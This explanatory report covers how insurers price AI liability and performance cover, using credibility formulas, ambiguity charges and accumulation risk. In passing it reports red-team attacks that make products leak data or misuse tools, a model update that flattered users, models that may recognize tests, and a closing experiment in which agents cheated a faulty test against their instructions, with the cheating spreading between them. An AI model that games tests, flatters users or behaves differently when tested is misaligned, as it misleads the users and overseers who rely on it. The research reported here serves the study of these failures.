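None of these cases shows an insurer setting a vehicle rate mainly from simulation. Swiss Re studied claims, Jang's method uses reported crashes, and Lemonade cites crash rates from Tesla's customers. Insurers generally negotiate cover for commercial fleets in private, so some may have used simulated rates without publishing this.

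## What do insurers that cover AI systems rely on today?

Insurers already sell cover for fraud detectors, chatbots and coding agents. The German reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and several start-ups have entered the market since 2025. Munich Re relies mainly on records of how often a model has been right. Start-ups that cover liability for chatbots and agents seldom have such records, so two of them, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, rely on tests instead.

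### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Munich Re sells insurance called aiSure to companies that promise customers their AI models will reach a certain accuracy. For example, if a company sells fraud-detection software to banks and its model falls short of the promised accuracy, the company compensates the banks and Munich Re reimburses the company. Munich Re also sells a version to businesses that use AI in their own operations.

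Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells such cover, up to €15 million, in partnership with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives possible targets, such as detecting 95% of defects in a factory or 98% of fraudulent transactions. The parties write the target into the policy, and a measured result below it triggers payment, but an outage or a cyberattack does not.

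Before offering cover, Munich Re's underwriters review how the developer chose its training data, built the model and monitors it. They then compare the model's past predictions with what happened. This comparison is fair only on held-out data, which the developer didn't use for training, because a model can do well on its training cases by memorizing them. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a slide presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, also includes stress tests and checks on how accuracy varies over time and between groups of cases. According to the broker Superscript's *AI & machine learning insurance*, the insurer and the developer agree on a target after a questionnaire and about three calls with the developer's technical team.

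The target depends on how much the model's accuracy varies as well as on its average, as Emerj, an AI research and media company, explains. In a made-up example, a model faces 100,000 fraudulent transactions a year. It catches 98.5% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points from year to year. The insurer pays $500 for each missed transaction beyond the number that the guarantee allows. If the yearly results follow a bell curve, the choice of target changes the cost enormously:

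| Guaranteed detection rate | Chance of a payout in a year | Expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost certain | $750,000 |
| 98.5% | 50% | $80,000 |
| 98% | 11% | $10,000 |
| 97.5% | 0.6% | $400 |

Prosiegel describes the product as insuring errors "above expectation", which fits the lower three rows. But Munich Re also gives the example of a guarantee that a model will catch all fraud, and the podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% guarantee for finding faults in solar panels. Under guarantees like these, the insurer also pays for expected errors, so the premium has to cover them.

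The yearly variation is the hardest number to estimate. An estimate of the standard deviation from five yearly results is typically off by about a third. If the standard deviation is really 0.6 points, the expected payout on the 98% guarantee rises from $10,000 to $34,000.

With this many transactions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04 points. Nearly all the variation must come from changes in the world, and Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when more customers start buying from abroad. In concept drift, the relationship between the evidence and the outcome changes, as when thieves learn to imitate normal purchases.

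### Why measured errors are easier to price

To price liability cover for the travel agency's chatbot, the underwriter had to guess what share of its wrong answers would become paid claims. Munich Re's fraud guarantee doesn't require anyone to be legally liable, and the contract sets what the insurer pays for a missed transaction, so the underwriter doesn't have to make that guess.

The errors are also much more common than the retailer's claims. At a miss rate of 1.5%, an estimate accurate to about 10% takes roughly 6,700 held-out fraud cases, compared with 50 million conversations for the retailer. The model's owner also usually learns the right answer, because cardholders report fraud and houses eventually sell.

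The insurer still has to assume that next year will resemble the test data, and some versions of the cover require more judgment. In one example from Munich Re, a bank uses its own AI model to value homes before it lends. Munich Re pays for mistakes that a human valuer wouldn't have made, so someone has to decide what a human valuer would have said.

Munich Re also covers lawsuits over discrimination and AI output that infringes copyright. A record of accurate predictions is little help with these risks, and the underwriter again has to estimate how many errors lead to claims.

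### Armilla's liability cover

Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025. The company is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, so it sells policies on behalf of insurers there, and they pay the claims. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among these insurers. In January 2026, Armilla raised its coverage limit to a total of $25 million per company.

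A month later, Armilla and Chaucer began offering a package with $10 million of cyber cover alongside the AI policy. According to Chaucer, the cyber policy responds first to breaches, ransomware and outages, while Armilla's policy covers losses from wrong outputs, poor performance or an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred. The two sides agreed in advance how to allocate losses, which should prevent some of the disputes that arise under silent cover.

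Armilla says it can price AI cover without years of claims data. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said in Thaler's *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* that the company had deployed hundreds of AI systems and tested many of them. He said the resulting data indicate how likely a system is to fail in a given field and use, and what losses could follow.

Testing many systems probably helps Armilla rank customers. An underwriter who has tested 50 customer-service agents can see whether the next one is unusually bad. But testing more agents wouldn't show what share of their failures end in a paid claim.

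Baiju Devani, another Armilla founder and its chief technology officer, has been more cautious. In a February announcement from Lockton Re (2026), Devani said the underwriting toolkit "needs to develop at pace" to model and price AI risks, and warned of a growing gap between what insurers intend to cover and what they actually cover.

One of Armilla's competitors is Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, which offers up to $9.25 million of generative AI liability cover per customer, with backing from Apollo, QBE and Atrium. Another is Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring would let Harbor count real tasks, which tests can't do, but Harbor wouldn't learn whether the actions it blocked would have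 led to claims.

### A certificate before a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a certification standard called AIUC-1. The standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Half of the controls are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the AI agent does.

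Certification takes four to eight weeks. After the customer has fixed any gaps in its safeguards and policies, AIUC attacks the live product, trying to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. An auditor accredited by AIUC then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. AIUC can also update the standard each quarter.

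ElevenLabs was the first company to get a policy this way, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It doesn't name the insurers or the policy limit. Lovable, whose product writes software from a user's description, was certified in August 2026. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that customers of a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's for the failures that the standard targets. According to the Pedowitz Group, a marketing firm that interviewed one of AIUC's founders, insurers at Lloyd's use AIUC's assessment to set terms and back the policies with their own money, so AIUC doesn't carry the main risk.

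In a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders described how test results could be used to set a price. The show's host has invested in the company. An insurer would estimate what each failure found by a red team would have cost, based on the insurer's experience with data leaks and court cases. The founders said that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that fixes often cut such rates by 90%.

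A fall from 25% to 2.5% helps the customer, but it doesn't give the insurer a claim frequency, which also depends on how many attacks criminals make. At 2.5%, the insurer should expect one success every four years if criminals make ten such attacks a year on the agent, and 25 successes a year if they make 1,000. The founders also admit that testing has no neat stopping point.

ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average only 417 per category. Even if these had been random samples of ordinary use with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7% for a category of that size. The retailer's premium was based on a rate 3,600 times lower.

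The main products differ as follows:

| Seller | What the insurer pays for | Main evidence | Highest published limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic with Munich Re | Accuracy below an agreed target | Past predictions compared with outcomes | €15 million | Mosaic and Munich Re |
| Armilla | Liability for a model's errors or an agent's actions | Tests of AI systems | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital, Convex and others at Lloyd's |
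| AIUC | Harm caused by a certified agent | Audit and quarterly tests | $50 million | Insurers at Lloyd's |

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

### Do better test results lower the premium?

At AIUC, who qualifies for cover clearly depends partly on test results. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, said in ElevenLabs' announcement that insurers offer cover "to those who earn it". The founders have been less definite about price. Kvist told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that systems that pass the audit could get better terms. Rajiv Dattani, another founder, said in the later interview that failing to meet requirements would affect the premium, much as reckless driving affects the price of car insurance. Neither said how large a discount would be.

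A certificate alone can't support a finely graded price, because an agent that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that passes easily. The audit report also contains pass and fail rates for each category, which an insurer could use. There seems to be no public information on whether any insurer does.

Munich Re says more directly that a model's quality and the stability of its performance "determine the premium", though it gives no figures. Test results can also change the guaranteed level of performance instead of the price. In the fraud example, suppose a second model catches 98% of fraud on average, with the same yearly variation as the first. A 97.5% guarantee on this model has the same expected payout as a 98% guarantee on the better one. The two developers could therefore pay the same premium, and the worse test result would only lower the guarantee to customers.

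### Gallagher Re's objections

Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI models are not fit for underwriting. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, said that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

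Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) argues that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. It adds that training for the same narrow tests may make models more alike, and that no fixed set of tests or safeguards can cover everything users might type.

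Top scores on several benchmarks are also too close to the maximum to distinguish models well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored about 98% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. That benchmark has only 164 problems, so the model got about three wrong, and its underlying error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 5%. An insurer couldn't use that score to justify charging one customer twice as much as another, even if short programming exercises were relevant to the risk it was insuring.

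Gallagher Re is also concerned about limited access to AI models. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. Insurers would then charge for uncertainty, which would raise costs for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants wider access (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

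The criticism of benchmarks is convincing, but it applies only partly to the insurance on sale. Munich Re uses a model's record in the customer's line of work rather than a public benchmark. AIUC tests the customer's product by attacking it and repeats the tests as the product changes, which is much of what Gallagher Re recommends. However, neither AIUC's attacks nor Armilla's tests are known to measure how often failures occur in ordinary use or how likely they are to affect many customers at once.

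Pocock's statement about restricted models is too strong when applied to performance guarantees. One of Anthropic's partners could give an insurer a record of the model's predictions and their outcomes, and the insurer could use it to price a guarantee without testing the model. Most other businesses can't deploy a restricted model, so they don't need cover for its mistakes. Restricted access is a bigger problem for cyber insurers, who have to estimate what attackers could do with a similar model.

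Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in this market too. It produced an earlier 2026 report on AI risks with Testudo, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*.

### Replies from sellers and testers

None of the sellers seems to have answered Gallagher Re directly, but AIUC's founders have addressed some of the same points. Dattani argues that historical data would be a worse guide than tests, because insurance claims involving the first version of ChatGPT would be almost no help in assessing a current agent. Kvist adds that someone always bears the risk. A hospital that deploys an uninsured agent has already implicitly guessed at the agent's failures, and Kvist expects insurers to guess better. Even if they do, they could still charge far too little.

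The founders also point out that they plan for insurers to pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so it would earn little or nothing if claims were high. This gives AIUC a reason to assess risks honestly, though the insurers have much more to lose. If they collected $10 million in premiums and paid $30 million in claims, AIUC would get no commission, while the insurers would lose at least $20 million. AIUC also sells certifications, typically for five- or six-figure sums, and keeps those fees regardless of claims.

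Testers are working on some of the technical problems. Gallagher Re credits the research group Epoch AI with combining internal and external benchmarks, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. The testing company Artificial Analysis now scores both how often models are right and how often they invent facts. Running its broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. If the insurer required a test of the retailer's agent every quarter at the same price, testing would cost about $20,000 a year, or 29% of the $70,000 premium.

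### The missing loss results

The best evidence for any of these methods would be a comparison of predicted and actual claims. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that guarantees of this kind already have a claims history because Munich Re has sold them since 2018. The newspaper gives no figures, and no loss ratio seems to be public for any product in the table.

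The growing number of products shows that insurers are willing to sell AI cover at current prices and limits, but those prices may be too low, since an insurer may accept early losses to gain customers and data.

Even a good early record could be misleading. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a $25 million limit and a premium of $100,000 a year, and each policy has a 1 in 200 chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer collects $10 million a year but should expect $12.5 million in claims, so it is charging too little. It still has a 37% chance of getting through its first two years without a claim. Armilla's policy has been on sale for about 20 months, which is less than the two years in this example.

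## How can a simulated estimate and early claims be combined in one price?

An insurer that sets its first price from tests has to decide at each renewal how much the claims so far should change that price. Two claims in a year could mean that the tests were wrong, or they could be bad luck. Actuaries have formulas for weighing a short claims record against an earlier estimate. These formulas also work for simulated estimates, but the insurer has to specify how wrong its simulations tend to be.

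### Credibility formulas

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, give the basic formula:

new estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

Z is the credibility of the observed record, between 0 and 1. If the earlier estimate was 200 claims a year, the observed record is 120 claims a year, and Z is 0.25, the new estimate is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 200 = 180 claims a year.

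The older way to choose Z is to set a standard for full credibility. A common standard is 1,082 claims, which gives a 90% chance that the observed frequency is within 5% of the true one. With fewer claims, Z is the square root of the ratio of claims to 1,082. Waymo's two injury claims in 25.3 million miles would get a Z of about 4%, leaving 96% of the weight on the earlier estimate, however poor it was. At that claim rate, full credibility would take nearly 14 billion miles.

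Bühlmann credibility, named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, takes the quality of the earlier estimate into account:

Z = E ÷ (E + K)

K = random variance in one customer's claims ÷ variance of true rates around the earlier estimate

E is the exposure so far, and the random variance is measured per unit of exposure. K is the exposure at which the claims record and the earlier estimate get equal weight. Noisy claims make K larger, and an unreliable earlier estimate makes it smaller.

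Jang calculated such weights for Waymo's crash reports, using the average of four cities as the earlier estimate. The results imply a K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 47 million miles and 134 crashes, had a Z of only 0.46. Its estimate was therefore 4.4 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.9 in its own record. Austin, with 7 million miles, had a Z of 0.12.

### Two claims in 25.3 million miles

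If claims arrive at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The insurer can describe its uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with two settings, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After n claims in E million miles, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + E in place of b. The updated estimate is its mean:

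updated rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + E)

This is Bühlmann's formula with *K* = *b*. The earlier estimate counts as much as *b* million miles of real driving that produced *a* claims.

Suppose a simulation suggests 0.2 injury claims per million miles, and the insurer gives it the weight of 10 million miles, so a is 2 and b is 10. The fleet then has two claims in 25.3 million miles, as Waymo did. A second insurer sees the same simulation and the same claims but gives the simulation the weight of 100 million miles:

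weight of 10 million miles: (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 25.3) = 0.113 claims per million miles

weight of 100 million miles: (20 + 2) ÷ (100 + 25.3) = 0.176 claims per million miles

The claims alone give a rate of 0.079 claims per million miles. At $100,000 per claim, the expected cost per million miles is $11,300 for the first insurer and $17,600 for the second, or 55% more. If claims continued at the same rate, the second insurer's estimate would fall to 0.113 only after 253 million miles.

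Early records also tend to understate claims, because people take time to make them. If past experience suggests that only half the claims from those 25.3 million miles have arrived, the insurer should count only half the miles. The first insurer's estimate then rises from 0.113 to 0.177.

### Where the weight should come from

The simulated estimate should not be weighted by the number of simulated miles. If a tester simulates a billion miles, predicts 200 claims and counts those miles as real, the updated rate is 202 ÷ 1,025.3, or 0.197 claims per million miles, and the real claims barely affect it. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's own claim rate, which may differ from the real one.

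The weight should reflect how far simulated rates usually are from claim rates. In a gamma distribution with shape a, the typical error is 1/√a of the mean. A weight of 10 million miles implies that simulations are typically off by 71%, and a weight of 100 million miles implies 22%.

An insurer can estimate this from earlier systems. Suppose it has covered 20 fleets, each predicted to have ten claims, and divides each fleet's actual claims by its predicted claims. The ratios average 1 and have a variance of 0.6. Chance alone would produce a variance of 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, so the other 0.5 comes from errors in the simulations. Then a is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, and b is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 million miles. If the ratios had averaged 1.5, the insurer would also need to raise its simulated rates by half.

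No such comparison seems to be public for AI systems, so for now insurers have to use their judgment to decide how much weight to give the simulated estimate. The weight should probably be small, because correcting a simulator with paired runs can make the estimated failure rate more accurate, but the insurer still has to guess how many failures become claims. In the travel agency example, that guess alone was typically off by a factor of four.

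The gamma distribution also leaves out a particular worry about simulations, which is that they are either roughly right or have missed an entire kind of failure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.2 claims per million miles and a 10% chance that it is 2. According to Mahler and Dean, Bühlmann's formula is the best straight-line approximation to the exact Bayesian answer. The two match for the gamma distribution, but here they differ:

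| Claims in the first million miles | Exact estimate | Bühlmann estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.52 |

Bühlmann's formula adds the same amount for every claim. The exact estimate nearly triples with the second claim, because two claims in a million miles would be very unlikely if the simulation were right. An insurer worried that the simulation may be wrong should investigate the second claim instead of waiting for the average to rise.

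### Discounting claims from old software

These formulas assume that the true rate stays the same, but a software update can abruptly raise or lower it. Suppose one version of an agent fails in 40% of a set of difficult test scenarios, and the next version fails in 4%. These figures are not claim frequencies, and the improvement in real use may be smaller if the new version is better at recognizing tests. But if claims fell in proportion, a price based on the old version's record would be ten times too high. Averaging the two test results would give 22%, which is not the failure rate of either version.

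One remedy is to multiply the old claims and the old miles by a discount factor d between 0 and 1:

updated rate = (a + d × old claims + new claims) ÷ (b + d × old miles + new miles)

In the example with a weight of 10 million miles, setting d to 0.5 raises the estimate just after the update from 0.113 to 0.132. Setting d to 0.1 raises it to 0.176, the same result as giving the simulation ten times the weight.

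Frequent updates limit how much an insurer can learn from claims. Suppose the retailer updates its customer-service agent every quarter, and each update halves the weight given to earlier conversations. At 250,000 conversations a quarter, the discounted record never exceeds the equivalent of 500,000 conversations, however long the retailer stays insured. If the simulated rate counts as much as a million conversations, Z, the weight on the retailer's own record, never exceeds one third. The quality of the simulation therefore affects every renewal price as well as the first price.

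Insurers with long records can estimate from data how much to discount older results. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) used ten years of results from 96 American commercial auto insurers and tested predictions on the last two years. A model that estimated the discount along with the credibility weights had 25% less prediction error than standard Bühlmann credibility, with an interval from 7% to 42%. The best discount multiplied a result's weight by about 0.84 per year of age for mid-sized insurers, but by only 0.13 for large ones, so their latest year got almost all the weight. AI insurers don't have ten years of results, and their discount should depend more on what changed in an update than on how much time has passed.

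Replaying old cases could help an insurer decide how much of the old record to keep after an AI system is updated. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) recommends this for AI models that insurers use in their own calculations, with the insurer rerunning historical cases on the old version after an update to see how much the results have changed. The retailer could similarly give last year's customer messages to both versions of its agent. If the answers about refunds hardly differ, the insurer has some reason to keep most of the old record, although the rare conversations that lead to claims may be missing from the sample.

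Another approach is to use old claims to learn about the simulator instead of the software version. At 0.2 claims per million miles, the simulator predicted 5.06 claims in 25.3 million miles, and there were two:

ratio of actual to simulated claims = (2 + 2) ÷ (2 + 5.06) = 0.57

Multiplying this ratio by the simulated rate of 0.2 gives 0.113 again. If the new version has a simulated rate of 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.057, and the insurer hasn't had to discard any claims. This works only if the simulator is wrong by the same proportion for both versions. A developer who fixes only the failures that show up in the simulator will lower the simulated rate much more than the real one.

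### Charging for an uncertain probability

Insurers often charge more than their best estimate justifies when they are unsure of the probability, which economists call ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked professional actuaries to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others were given the same number as a best estimate but were told that experts disagreed and told to have no confidence in it. The 24 versions of the question also varied the chance of a breakdown (0.1%, 1% or 10%), the number of computers the manufacturer expected to sell (10,000 or 100,000), and whether breakdowns were independent or would affect every computer at once. In total, 469 actuaries replied.

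For independent breakdowns, the expected loss averaged 85% of the price actuaries quoted when experts agreed and 56% when they disagreed. For breakdowns that would affect every computer, the figures were 60% and 36%. Actuaries also quoted higher prices relative to the expected loss for rarer breakdowns, so customers whose AI systems seldom fail may face the same markup. Six actuaries, all of whom had been given an ambiguous probability, refused to insure at all.

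The actuaries' notes contain simple rules of thumb. One actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 as a "conf factor", apparently for confidence, and another added a 20% hedge. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature on how large the adjustment should be.

A similar survey of insurance underwriters, by Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, included a 1% chance that an underground chemical tank would leak and cause a $1 million loss. The expected loss was $10,000, and the underwriters were told to leave out expenses and profit:

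| What the underwriters knew | Typical premium |
|---|---|
| Probability and size of loss | $17,500 |
| Size of loss, but experts disagreed about the probability | $27,000 |
| Probability, but the loss could be anywhere from zero to $2 million | $24,400 |
| Neither with confidence | $32,300 |

The amounts are rough because only 32 underwriters priced the tank, and they couldn't lose a customer by quoting too much in a hypothetical case. But reinsurers also charged more for ambiguity, and interviews with them suggest that the source of the ambiguity matters. They would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price, but they tended to refuse at any price if it wasn't clear how good the information was. A simulated failure rate with no record of past accuracy could easily fall into that last category, in which case a larger ambiguity charge wouldn't persuade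 them to cover the risk.

Charges can also compound. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each add 25% without telling the others, the price almost doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters state their adjustments openly.

The insurer has a good reason to charge something extra. For the thousand retailers in the first example, total claims of $40 million had a standard deviation of $0.9 million from chance alone. If one simulation supplies the frequency for all of them and is typically off by 71%, the standard deviation rises to about $28 million. The insurer then needs much more capital to survive a bad year, and investors expect a return on that capital.

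Dietz and Walker (2017) turned this reasoning into a theory of how large the charge should be. The insurer sets:

price = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital needed

To find the capital, the insurer takes the highest and lowest available estimates of the chance that losses exceed it, and averages them with a weight α on the highest. It holds just enough for this average to stay below a limit, such as 1 in 200. In a made-up example, two models give these chances:

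| Capital | Chance that losses exceed it, optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Average with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| $150 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

With an α of 0.5, the insurer needs $100 million of capital. If the expected loss is $8 million and capital costs 10% a year, the premium before expenses is $18 million. An insurer that trusts only the optimistic model would charge $13 million, and one that trusts only the pessimistic model would charge $23 million. Under the theory, the insurer still has to choose α, but α has a clear meaning, and the insurer can calculate the rest of the charge.

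*A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* (2020) describes a simpler measure, the largest difference between the fair premiums under plausible models. For the two weights in the driving example, this difference is about $6,200 per million miles.

Competition can erode these charges. If five insurers make independent estimates that are right on average but typically off by 30%, the lowest estimate will be about 35% too low on average, and the customer will probably choose the insurer that made it. In a computer simulation by Bi, Zhao and colleagues (*Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, 2025), small insurers competing with large ones adopted more aggressive attitudes to ambiguity.

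### Contracts that depend less on the first price

An insurer can also reduce its losses from a wrong first estimate by selling a three-month policy, which lets it change the price soon after new tests. It won't learn much from claims in three months, because the retailer's agent should cause only one every six months. If the simulated rate counts as much as data from a million conversations, three months without claims lowers the estimated frequency by just 20%. Claims under an old policy can also arrive after the insurer has raised the price.

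An experience-adjusted premium changes with the number of claims during the policy year. Instead of a fixed $70,000, the retailer could pay $45,000 at the start and $12,500 for each claim, up to four claims. If the true average is two claims a year, the premium averages about $69,000. If it is four, the premium averages $85,000 and the expected loss ratio is 94%, compared with 114% at the fixed price. The insurer still loses money after expenses, but much less. The retailer carries more of the risk and pays $95,000 in a year with four or more claims, which happens about one year in seven even if the estimate was right.

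A low initial limit caps the insurer's losses if the estimate is far too low. If the agent causes 20 claims a year instead of the estimated two, an annual limit of $100,000 cuts the insurer's payout from $400,000 to $100,000. The insurer can raise the limit as the claims record grows, though customers may not want a policy that leaves them with most of a large loss.

Deductibles give customers a reason to prevent failures, but they can make the price more sensitive to the estimate. Suppose the retailer pays for its first two claims each year and the insurer pays for the rest. If the true average is two claims a year, the insurer's expected cost is about $10,800. If the true average is four, the expected cost is $42,200, almost four times as much. If the retailer instead pays 20% of every claim, the insurer's expected cost only doubles when the average doubles. But if the insurer also charges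 20% less, its loss ratio is just as far off as it would be without the sharing.

Insurers can also share a policy. At Lloyd's, a lead insurer agrees the terms with the broker, and others take smaller shares on the same terms. In a simulation by Bi and colleagues, where the leader took half of each risk, this arrangement encouraged more cautious pricing and reduced bankruptcies. Sharing a policy limits what each insurer can lose on it, but the followers accept the leader's price, so they may all be relying on the same simulated failure probability.

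## What if many insured systems fail at once?

Suppose two insurers each sell 1,000 policies, and every policy has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The first insurer's customers use unrelated systems. It should expect about ten claims a year, and $19 million would cover its claims in about 199 years out of 200. The second insurer's customers all depend on one AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that triggers a claim on every policy. That insurer would owe $1 billion in a year when the fault occurred and nothing in other years.

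The expected loss is $10,000 per policy in both cases, and testing each customer's system separately would give the same 1% failure rate. But the second insurer needs about 50 times as much money to survive a bad year. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, and even exact failure rates for the individual systems don't measure it.

### Why selling more policies doesn't help

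Xu and colleagues, who priced AI agents from logs of their actions, also give a simple model of a common cause. Each year is a bad year for every policy with probability q and an ordinary year otherwise. Within a given year, the policies' losses are independent. As the number of policies grows:

variance of the average loss → q(1 − q) × (mean loss in a bad year − mean loss in an ordinary year)²

If q is 1% and the mean loss per policy is $1 million higher in a bad year, the standard deviation approaches:

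√(0.01 × 0.99) × $1,000,000 = $99,500

Suppose each policy's own losses also have a standard deviation of $300,000. Pooling removes that part but leaves the rest:

| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, no common cause | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $316,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $104,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $99,500 |

For 10,000 policies, total claims have a standard deviation of nearly $1 billion. As with rare storms, insurers can't determine q, the annual probability of a bad year, from a short record. If q is 1%, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a bad one.

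Spreading customers across providers helps if the providers fail independently. With three providers, each serving a third of the customers and each with a 1% chance of a bad year, the standard deviation falls from $99,500 to about $57,400. If the three always fail together, it stays at $99,500. The insurer therefore needs to know how many customers share a provider and whether different providers' models fail at the same time.

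### Shared providers

More than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), according to Trout and colleagues. Their figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on.

A provider can change thousands of customers' systems in a day. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

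Trout and colleagues mention two things that reduce the danger. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices. If a model starts giving plausible but wrong answers about refunds, developers may not realize they need to switch.

Some shared causes of loss aren't technical. For example, one appeal court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for mistakes that previously cost them nothing. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through policy exclusions, but expect this to change quickly as agents take on more important work.

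### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on errors, even when they came from different companies, so an insurer can't assume that better models will make more varied errors.

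Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reasonably concludes from earlier studies of shared wrong answers that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

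Insurers also can't work out the chance that three or more systems will fail together from how often each pair does. Suppose systems A and B each fail half the time, independently. If system C fails exactly when A and B have the same result, all three fail together 25% of the time. If C fails exactly when their results differ, the three never fail together. In both cases, failures are uncorrelated between any two systems, so each pair fails together 25% of the time.

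Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula, a standard way to build joint probabilities from pairwise correlations, predicted only 2.3%. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. An insurer that modeled its portfolio from pairwise correlations could similarly underestimate joint failures and hold too little capital.

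These studies concern shared errors on test questions, which don't necessarily lead to simultaneous claims. If every model gets the same rare tax question wrong and customers ask it at a steady rate, the insurer receives a few claims at a time and can price them. The danger is a sudden change that makes the question common. If every model misapplies a new tax rule, thousands of accounting agents could make the same error in the same month, whichever provider their owners chose.

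### Agents that copy one another

Failures can also spread from one agent to the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave them a programming problem with a faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and the others could see the code that six neighbors had written in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

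Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents warned that the test was faulty, 12% cheated in that later round. In a separate experiment, 7% of agents running the same model cheated when they worked alone. Testing one agent at a time could therefore give a failure rate several times too low for an agent that works in a group.

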